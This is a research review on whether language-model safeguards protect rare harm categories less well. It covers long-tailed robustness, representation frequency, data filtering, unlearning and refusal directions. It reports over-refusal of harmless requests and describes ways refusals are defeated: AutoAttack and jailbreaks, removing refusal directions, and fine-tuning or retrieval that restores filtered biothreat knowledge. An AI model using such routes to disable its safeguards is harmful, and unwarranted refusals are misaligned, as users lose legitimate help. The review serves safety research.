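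Fang and colleagues proved minority collapse only in the limit of infinite imbalance and found the finite threshold by computation. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) credits Hong and Ling with deriving the threshold's exact value in 2024. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together.

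As with overlapping features, refusals would be little affected if a model confused rare hazards only with each other. But Fang's networks often mistook rare classes for common ones. That would be worse for a safeguard, because most requests to a chatbot are harmless and a rare hazard could be mistaken for one of them.

### Robustness on long-tailed images

*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether rare classes are also easier to attack. The researchers removed images from CIFAR-10 until the largest class had 50 times as many as the smallest, and allowed an attacker to change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. An ordinary network classified 77.2% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, accuracy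 was 62.3% on unaltered images and 28.2% under AutoAttack. Both accuracies were lower for rarer classes.

They then combined adversarial training with standard remedies for imbalance. The last column below is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, which is the same calculation as the resilience gap.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 62.3% | 28.2% | 34.2 points |
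| Showing rare classes more often | 58.6% | 24.3% | 34.4 points |
| Giving rare classes more weight in the loss | 64.3% | 29.0% | 35.3 points |
| Adjusting each class's score for its frequency | 74.5% | 30.6% | 43.9 points |
| Wu and colleagues' own method | 74.5% | 32.0% | 42.5 points |

Adjusting for class frequency raised clean accuracy by 12 points but accuracy under attack by only 2.4 points. If safeguards behave the same way, extra training on a rare hazard could make a model refuse plain requests about it while leaving jailbreaks almost as effective as before. Testing with weak attacks could also make a remedy look better than it is. One rescaling method scored 39.1% under a weaker standard attack but 28.2% under AutoAttack, no better than adversarial training alone.

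The long-tailed dataset was also smaller than the original, so Wu and colleagues compared it with a balanced dataset of the same total size. Accuracy still fell from common to rare classes in the long-tailed dataset, and the most common classes were more robust than in the balanced one. The likely reason is that the network is biased towards common classes, which makes it easy to change a prediction to a common class but hard to change it from one.

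Frequency was not the only cause, however. Even when every class had the same number of pictures, the network was much less robust on birds, cats and deer than on the other classes, and its representations of cat pictures partly overlapped with those of other classes. This overlap is analogous to a harm category whose requests resemble harmless ones.

Later methods have improved robustness without removing the gap. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) combined a loss that accounts for class frequency with altered copies of the training images, and beat Wu and colleagues' method by 6.66 points under AutoAttack. They attribute the benefit of the copies to greater variety. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) improved accuracy on rare classes by having the network learn partly from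 a second network trained on a balanced sample.

*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) still reports that accuracy under attack was about ten points lower on rare classes than over all classes. In the most robust of the method's four variants, it was 25.0% on rare classes and 34.8% overall, compared with 62.0% and 68.3% on unaltered images. About two thirds of the gap under attack therefore existed before any attack. Under attack, rare classes were also often misclassified as plausible common ones, which fits the bias that Wu and colleagues found.

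### Rare harm categories as subgroups

The networks in these experiments had to identify the right class. A chatbot mostly has to decide whether to refuse, so a rare harm category is a subgroup of the requests it should refuse, not a class of its own. Minority collapse and the long-tailed robustness results therefore apply more directly to classifiers that identify the type of harm than to refusals.

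In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful prompts, and half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". Its answers to harmless prompts were far more varied. They also trained a model to give one fixed refusal, and within about 100 steps it did so almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts left out of training. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. The refusal result is encouraging for rare categories because the model did not have to learn a separate response to each hazard. But the left-out prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar hazards.

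Feldman's theory applies to subgroups within a class, but a model needs to memorise examples of a rare subgroup only when it can't infer the right response from other examples. If it can infer from examples about fraud and hate that it should refuse a request about nerve agents, it doesn't need to memorise an example about nerve agents. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on harmful political prompts alone reduced unsafe answers on broader benchmarks, though in the strongest case false refusals on a test of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. The theory therefore predicts trouble mainly for hazards that don't resemble the common ones.

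A model can also learn misleading cues from common examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training teaches models to react to wording that merely accompanies harmful requests, which makes them refuse harmless requests with similar wording. The same shortcut might make a model miss a rare hazard that people describe in different words, although Xue and colleagues studied only false refusals.

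Researchers who study such failures often report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts, ten of them about a rare weapon, and a model refuses only five of those ten but all of the others. Its average refusal rate is 99.5%, but its worst-group rate is 50%. Ten prompts are also too few to rule out a serious weakness. A model that answers a quarter of all requests about the weapon would still refuse all ten about 6% of the time.

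*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups, which were not visible in the overall scores. The weak subgroups were rare, but they also had poor labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations, so rarity was only one of several causes.

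Subgroups are often unlabelled. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) shows that, in a simplified model of the data, standard training can do arbitrarily badly on a rare unlabelled subgroup. It proposes training a network, clustering the examples in each class by the network's activations, and training again with a focus on the worst-performing cluster. For safeguards, this could reveal a poorly protected group of harms that no policy document names, but only if the model's activations set that group apart. If the activations don't distinguish rare hazards from one another, as the hypothesis claims, clustering may miss them.

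In safety tests, some language models protect some groups less well than others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* audited 21 models. The highest rate of unsafe answers for any group was 9.0%, from Airavata, a small model built for India, on toxic prompts about mental disability. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported group rates ranged from 0.04% to 0.20%. Uneven protection is therefore not inevitable, or at least good safety training can make it very small.

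*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Their average score was 0.715 for hate speech under Instagram's rules but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed harms and false alarms. *Poly-Guard* suggests that developers had underrepresented some risks. But the guardrails resisted attacks better in high-severity categories. If those categories were rarer in the training data, developers' work on them may have more than offset the effect of rarity.

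### What reweighting and pretraining can fix

The main reply to all this is that developers can correct for imbalance. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. If 1% of the examples have a loss of 1.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the small group contributes only about 9% of the total, even though its loss is ten times as high. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst group. A common version repeatedly updates each group's weight:

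new weight ∝ old weight × exp(*η* × group loss)

*η* sets how quickly the weights adjust. If two groups start with equal weight and have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, one update with *η* = 1 gives the group with the higher loss 71% of the weight.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, applied this to refusal training. They first taught a model to refuse harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on other data and recorded which prompts began to get harmful answers. Many of the same prompts got harmful answers whichever data they used. The model's behaviour on these prompts was also more sensitive to small changes in its weights. In tests with four different fine-tuning tasks, models trained with group DRO were less harmful after fine-tuning than models trained with the alternative methods.

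Chen and colleagues say that easily forgotten examples are often underrepresented in the safety data, so their study is the closest of these to the hypothesis. However, they grouped examples by whether the model forgot them, not by harm category. The easily forgotten group was smaller, but its examples may have been difficult or ambiguous cases of common harms.

Gains from rebalancing vary widely. Fang and colleagues repeated the pictures of rare classes up to 1,000 times. This raised accuracy on those classes from 15.3% to 41.1% in one network, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% in another. Repeating the pictures 1,000 times, which would have made the classes equal in size, never gave the best result. In a small test on mathematics problems, the method in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raised a language model's accuracy on the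 worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%, but it targets difficult problems rather than rare ones.

Some guardrail developers already rebalance their training data. *DT-Guard* (2026) sampled training examples by risk category so that common categories such as prejudice would not crowd out sparse ones. But rebalancing can cause false alarms. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for Taiwanese users, found that a version trained on data with the natural share of unsafe content, about 7%, raised fewer false alarms than one trained on balanced data. That comparison concerned the balance between safe and unsafe text, but a developer who greatly increases the share of chemical-weapons examples might similarly block more ordinary chemistry.

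Pretraining also distinguishes language models from the networks in Fang and colleagues' experiments, for which six pictures of a coat could be all the information they ever had about coats. A language model may have been trained on thousands of passages about a hazard before refusal training begins, so refusal training only has to connect an existing representation to a response the model can already produce. Developers can also write varied new examples instead of repeating the same six. The image results therefore probably overstate the problem for hazards that are rare only in safety training. Pretraining helps less when a hazard is also scarce in the pretraining text, which is the case the hypothesis is mainly about.

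### Over-refusal and imbalanced training

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use research on long-tailed data to study a different imbalance. They ask why models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, even when the training data includes such requests with helpful answers. In long-tailed image data, common classes can shift the boundary between classes so that examples of rare classes fall on the wrong side. Chen and colleagues argue that harmful requests have a similar effect on harmless requests that resemble them.

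The evidence comes from gradients, the weight changes computed from each training example. Gradients from different harmful prompts were very similar, so together they moved the model strongly towards refusal. For harmless prompts that looked dangerous, this combined gradient was closer in direction to the gradient for refusing than to the one for helping. The remedy removes the refusal component from the updates for these harmless prompts and trains the model to keep their representations apart from those of harmful prompts. On one test, Gemma-7B-it answered 92% of such harmless prompts with the remedy, compared with 81% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on a test of harmful requests went from 96% to 97%.

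Chen and colleagues treated the 200 harmful prompts in the training set as a single group, so they did not test whether safeguards are weaker for rare harm categories. If gradients are as similar across harm categories as within them, training on common harms should also make the model more likely to refuse rare ones, which would count against the hypothesis. A rare category whose gradients point in a different direction would benefit less. Researchers could test this by measuring gradient similarity separately for each category.

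## How the amount of training text changes a model's representation of a concept

If a hazard rarely appears in the pretraining text, a model may represent it poorly before refusal training begins. Researchers can check this in models whose pretraining text is public by counting how often a concept appears and measuring how the model represents it. They can also train new models on different amounts of text about one subject. Both methods suggest that concepts with more training text have representations that are easier to detect and control. But scarcity may also reduce the danger, because the model can provide less information about the hazard.

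### Counting facts in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often facts appeared in the training text of three language models. They started with 25 groups of facts, called relations, such as countries and their capitals or people and their mothers, and dropped one because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For each relation, they tested whether one simple formula could approximate the model's calculation:

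*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the hidden state for the subject, such as France, at a middle layer, and *o* is the final hidden state, from which the model produces the object, such as Paris. They estimated *W*, a grid of numbers, and *b*, a list of numbers, from eight examples of the relation. If the same *W* and *b* work for nearly every country, the model represents the relation linearly.

To score a relation, they edited the subject's hidden state and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. For example, they might edit the hidden state for Miles Davis to make the model say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They called the share of successful edits "causality" and treated a relation that scored above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

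The researchers counted a fact each time its subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text. Relations became nearly perfectly linear once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The correlation between these counts and causality was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of objects alone.

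These thresholds are low. OLMo-7B's training text contains about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 appearances amount to one every 2 billion tokens. If similar thresholds apply to hazards, a nerve agent described on thousands of web pages would easily exceed them, and only obscure hazards would fall below. The two larger models also needed fewer appearances than the smallest one, though three models are too few to show that size made the difference.

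The study is observational, so something other than frequency might explain the pattern. People write about capitals more often than about constellations, but the link between a country and its capital may also be simpler to learn. Merullo and colleagues ruled out one alternative, the total amount of training. They examined the OLMo models at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and relations that had passed the threshold scored highly even at the earliest stage. But they did not test the effect of frequency directly by training a model on text with fewer mentions of France.

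Facts also differ from hazards in that a factual relation connects one name to another, whereas a refusal depends on recognising that a request belongs to a dangerous class. The study left out associations that are not facts, such as the one between pilots and men, partly because they are harder to count. Associations with danger would be at least as hard to count, since a text can describe something dangerous without using the word "dangerous".

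Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the relation's causality in OLMo-7B was 44%. Yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, so it had evidently learned most of these facts without representing them in one consistent linear form. This matters for safeguards because a model might likewise learn useful facts about a rare hazard without having a clean direction for it. But only two of the 24 relations had accuracy far above their causality, and both were rare in the training text.

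### From representation to control

A linear representation is useful for safety partly because it makes steering easier. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly a model's output step could read a concept from the activations. Across 24 families of concepts, this measure had correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering in each of five models. If a model does not represent a concept at all, no steering method works. If it represents the concept non-linearly, simple steering fails but other methods might succeed.

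The measure from Gemma predicted the effect of steering in two other models almost as well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Whether steering works therefore seems to depend largely on the concept. Text frequency could be the reason, because developers train on similar web text, but some concepts may simply be harder to represent linearly.

Steering also becomes possible at different points in training for different concepts. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) followed concepts such as anger through training and found that steering started to work as the model separated a concept's representation from others, and that the concept's presence in the activations was not enough. This is consistent with rare concepts becoming steerable late or never, but it does not show that frequency determines the order in which concepts become steerable.

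### Rare concepts in a feature dictionary

Researchers usually have to find a commercial model's features before they can study them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many directions, so each direction tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code.

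They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features.

They then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Elements that the text mentioned often nearly always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, which is roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features to have an even chance.

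This is a limit of the dictionary, and the model may do better. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary can also represent a concept by combining features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" for New York City. The dictionaries were trained on a mixture of text very similar to the model's own, so the same concepts were rare in both, and Templeton and colleagues could not tell which rarity mattered.

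The OLMo results suggest that a model can represent concepts too rare to have a feature in the dictionary. The threshold for OLMo-7B was once in 2 billion tokens, which is more than 150 times rarer than the dictionary's threshold of once in 12 million. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the two studies counted different things. Still, a developer who used such a dictionary to monitor a model could find a feature for biological weapons in general but none for a particular pathogen, even if the model represented that pathogen well.

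### Training models on more toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, changed the training text. They began with a toy transformer, a very small language model whose hidden states had four dimensions. It learned 12 sequences of symbols, so the directions representing them had to overlap, as the theory of superposition describes. Four of the sequences came from one of three sources, which supplied less training data than the other two.

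They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of *i* = max |cos(*i*, *j*)| over all other features *j*

With 12 features in four dimensions, the lowest possible average entanglement is √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In practice, features with plenty of training data averaged about 0.8. Underrepresented features were more entangled when their data was scarce, but fell towards that level as their data increased. The researchers repeated the training ten times for each mixture of data. Unlike the earlier toy models of superposition, this network learned to predict sequences, which makes it a little more like a language model.

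The measure treats features that point in opposite directions as completely entangled, although a ReLU can separate them, so a feature with a high score is not necessarily hard to detect. Such features are hard to steer, however, because increasing one decreases the other.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens and raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

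Training on more 4chan text made the models better at detecting toxicity. To see why, researchers trained a probe on each attention head, one of the many small components in a model's layers. When 25% of the training text was toxic, average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with clean text, but the number of heads with unusually high accuracy increased more clearly. This increase matters because the steering method changes only the 30 most accurate heads.

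The next experiment tested whether the better representation made toxicity easier to suppress. The table compares models trained with clean text and with 10% toxic text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and lower is better. The last two columns show the error in predicting ordinary web text, and a higher number means the treatment did more damage to the model's general ability.

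| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic | Error, clean | Error, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
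| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score fell to 16.25, less than half the clean model's 36.30, with almost no loss of general ability. Toxicity under steering was lowest when about 10% of the training text was toxic. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary with the size of the model and its training data.

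Stronger steering did more damage to the model trained on toxic text, so it is fairer to compare treatments that did similar damage. Medium steering raised that model's error to 2.85, and strong steering raised the clean model's error to 2.88. In this comparison, the toxic-trained model was much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The benefit of training on toxic text is clear for weak steering but depends on the test when the steering is stronger.

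Developers mostly rely on further training rather than steering, and the results for further training were mixed. After fine-tuning on example answers, the ToxiGen scores differed only slightly, at 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the model with 10% toxic text. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the difference was larger, with scores of 38.86 and 27.45 respectively.

### What the toxicity experiment implies for rare hazards

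Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack with 200 harmful prompts. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with 10% toxic text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, which correspond to 92 and 77 of the 200 prompts. The standard error of the difference between these two rates is

√(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200) ≈ 0.049

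or 4.9 percentage points. The observed difference of 7.5 points is only about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 17 points. Sampling error alone could therefore explain the apparent benefit of toxic training text. (If both models faced the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt might give a narrower interval.) The effect of steering itself was much too large to be chance, since it cut the attack success rate by 34 points in one model and 43.5 in the other.

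This experiment is still the best evidence that text frequency affects how easily developers can control a model, because it changed the frequency while keeping the amount of clean text fixed. It supports the hypothesis's first claim, that models represent rare concepts worse, and partly supports the second, that worse representations make models harder to control. The attack results don't settle the third claim.

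The toxicity result may not apply to a rare weapon, though. A toxic share of 10% means roughly 2 billion tokens, and even the smallest non-zero share was about 1 billion, while an obscure hazard might have a few thousand. Toxicity is also a broad property of language that appears to some extent even in cleaned web text, so the clean model had already seen some. Some of the improvement could also come from learning to recognise 4chan's slang and format, or from training on more text in total.

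### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

For hazards that depend on technical knowledge, removing training text can itself be a safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. The stronger version of the filtering removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main pretraining set. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

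The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject, and on the original test the longest answer was correct 46% of the time. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a format in which the model never sees the choices together. In that format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

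The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing material, which an attacker who has a model's weights can use to restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, while the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is a modest amount of computing for a serious attacker, but O'Brien and colleagues think good training data could be harder to obtain. The test they used and its accompanying documents had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

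*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The most effective version replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

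Filtering knowledge out of the training text is probably easier when that knowledge is rare. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text. A developer can remove a few thousand papers on a pathogen without losing much else, but could hardly remove every text from which a model might learn to be rude.

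### Unlearning common and rare facts

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, a process called unlearning. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether knowledge is harder to remove when it appears more often in the training text. They trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies and repeated some of them ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about, for example, where certain people worked.

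In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both common and rare biographies. But when the model had to complete a biography from its beginning, it retained about 20 points more accuracy on the common ones. The model still had the knowledge but had mostly lost the ability to give it in answer to a question. Larger models retained even more of this hidden knowledge.

OLMo-7B showed the same pattern with real facts, such as capitals and the authors of books. It forgot rare facts faster and more completely than common ones, which appeared at least 100 times as often in its training text. Even when it stopped giving the answer for a common fact, it could often still identify that answer as correct in a true-or-false test.

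Training the models to say "I don't know" was the exception. Accuracy at completing biographies stayed at or above 98% for both groups, so the training removed almost no knowledge, common or rare. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorised the phrase. Refusal training may similarly leave dangerous knowledge intact, which would explain why an attack that disables refusal can recover it.

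However, some rare examples may be hard to remove. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses Feldman's definition of memorisation and argues that unusual, highly memorised examples take more steps to unlearn and that removing them may do more damage to the rest of the model. Both findings could be right, because a fact that appears in many documents has many traces to erase, while an odd example that appears once may have required a special adjustment to the model. An obscure hazard should therefore be easy to remove if the model has barely learned it, but might not be if the model has memorised it word for word.

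### Recognising a hazard without knowing much about it

The toxicity results suggest that removing hazardous text could make refusal harder to teach. Rathi and Radford tested this with their medical models and found that probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. The small difference shrank as the models grew. So a model could lose most of its knowledge of a field and still be able to identify text from that field.

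They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think that the placeholder model learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model that has never been trained to predict those words can easily detect them. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way, so a model must have learned about toxicity to detect it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge, which filtering can remove, and tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

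A dangerous request can resemble either case. A question full of technical terms is like the medical case, and may be unfamiliar enough that the model refuses. A request that describes the same hazard in everyday language lacks that cue. Natural rarity may also be closer to document filtering than to placeholders, because scattered mentions of the hazard remain in texts about other things. If so, document filtering, which generalised badly, is the more relevant comparison, although nobody has tested this on real hazards.

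Unfamiliarity is also an imprecise basis for refusal. Probes on the filtered models did not reliably distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease, two fields within the medical material that the filters targeted. A model could similarly refuse everything about virology because it can't tell questions about vaccines from questions about weapons. That would stop some misuse, but it would also prevent doctors and many researchers from using the model for virology.

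How much harm a model does depends on both its refusals and its knowledge:

rate of harmful help = rate of failing to refuse × share of those answers that are useful

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on plenty of text about a hazard fails to refuse 5% of requests, and that 80% of the answers it gives would be useful to an attacker. It gives harmful help in response to 4% of requests. A model trained on very little such text might fail to refuse 30% of requests, but if only 5% of its answers are useful, it gives harmful help in response to 1.5%. The second model's rate of unsafe responses, as usually measured, is six times higher, even though the model is less dangerous.

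The worst case may be between these two, when a model knows enough about a hazard to be useful but represents it too poorly to refuse reliably. In the constellation result, the model recalled most of the facts from about 21 appearances each, which shows that this combination can occur with ordinary facts.

The second model's advantage also disappears if an attacker can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers to questions about biological threats, and the models used them well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this but failed when an attacker also fine-tuned the model. If a search tool made the second model's answers as useful as the first's, the second model would give harmful help 24% of the time instead of 1.5%, and its weaker refusals would matter a great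 deal.

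## Whether refusal carries over from common harms to rare ones

Refusal can carry over from common harms to rare ones if the model recognises harm in general, but not if it learns each category separately. Researchers have studied this by comparing the directions inside a model that correspond to different harm categories. They have also changed models using data from one category or language and tested them on others.

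### One refusal direction and a separate harm signal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that adding one direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them refuse fewer harmful ones. If every refusal depends on this direction, a rare category doesn't need its own refusal mechanism. But an attack that suppresses the direction would then disable refusals in every category at once, however well the model represents the hazard.

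A refusal direction doesn't explain how the model decides that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent a request's harmfulness at its last token and refusal elsewhere. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from 2025 that harm signals vary between categories but also have a large part in common.

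A model can fail to refuse because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Rarity should mostly cause the first kind of failure, since the step from detecting harm to refusing is presumably much the same for every category.

### Eleven refusal directions

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted 11 refusal directions from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six directions concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four concerned requests that the model could not carry out or that were too vague to answer. The last direction came from harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each direction is the difference between the average activation on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and the average on 32 harmless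 prompts.

In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is only 16% to 36% for a typical pair. These figures may overstate the similarity, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

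Yet all 11 directions had nearly the same effect when the researchers used them to steer the models. Stronger steering made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the refusal rates were about the same for every direction. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. Some led them to cite a policy, while others led them to ask for missing information or deflect the question.

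This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem, because it shows only that many different changes can trigger a refusal, not that the model normally relies on the same signal in every category. Removing a direction is a better test, because it reveals which refusals depended on it. When Joad and colleagues removed a general safety direction, refusals collapsed across the safety categories from two of the benchmarks, including hate speech and help with crime. The refusal rate stayed at roughly 30% to 50% for the four kinds of request that models decline for reasons other than safety. Refusals of different harms therefore seem to share a component, while refusals for other reasons seem to depend partly on something else.

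*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports a similar division in Gemma-2-9B. It compares harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and controlled substances, with questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The model initially refused every prompt in both groups. Switching off 250 features associated with harmful requests lowered the refusal rate for those requests to 55% and left the rate for questions about the model at 100%. Switching off 250 features associated with questions about the model lowered the rate for those questions to 35% and left the rate for harmful requests at 95%. The percentages are rough because each group had at most 20 prompts, but each intervention clearly had much more effect on the kind of refusal it targeted.

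Neither study examined a rare hazard separately from common harms. Their results make it plausible that a request about an obscure toxin would trigger the usual refusal if the model recognised it as harmful, but neither study tested whether it would.

### What remains after removing the shared harm direction

Park and colleagues looked more closely at recognition. They took 11 harm categories from an existing benchmark and wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each. The two prompts in a pair had the same topic and sentence form, but only one had a harmful purpose. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave each category's harm direction. A further 100 pairs, drawn about evenly from all the categories, gave the shared harm direction. They then removed the shared part from each category's direction:

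category residual = *v* − (*v* · *g*)*g*

Here *v* is the category's harm direction and *g* is the shared harm direction, scaled to length 1. The product *v* · *g* measures how far *v* extends along *g*. In two dimensions, if *g* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6), the residual is (0, 0.6). The residual is always at right angles to *g*, so it contains only what distinguishes the category from harm in general.

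The researchers did this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To test whether the residuals still carried a harm signal, they asked each model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, added a residual to the activations, and counted how often the answer changed from no to yes. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The residuals for the other five categories, which included malware and fraud, had little or no effect.

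This order was largely the same across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two models order the 11 categories identically, was 0.97 for Gemma and Llama, 0.92 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 for Llama and Qwen. Ranking the residuals by how often they led to refusals gave lower correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59 for the same pairs. In Qwen, the hate residual increased the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity increased that share by 5.1 points but led to a refusal rate of 7.1%.

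Most categories seem to depend mainly on the shared harm direction, as one would expect if each benefits from what the model learns about the others. But the categories with weak residuals, such as fraud and malware, are not obviously rare, since the web has plenty of text about them. Subject matter may explain the pattern better than rarity. Sexual or hateful text is often objectionable whatever its purpose, so a signal for the topic is also a signal for harm. Malware and ordinary software differ mainly in their purpose, which the shared direction may already capture. That would also explain why three separately trained models agreed.

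Park and colleagues also found that a residual can strengthen the shared signal later in the network. They added each residual at one layer, where it was at right angles to the shared harm direction, and most residuals moved the activations at later layers towards the shared direction more than random directions did. A model may therefore first identify a particular kind of harm and then convert that into a general harm signal. If so, a poorly represented hazard could produce a weak general signal, and the shared direction would help less than it does for a familiar harm.

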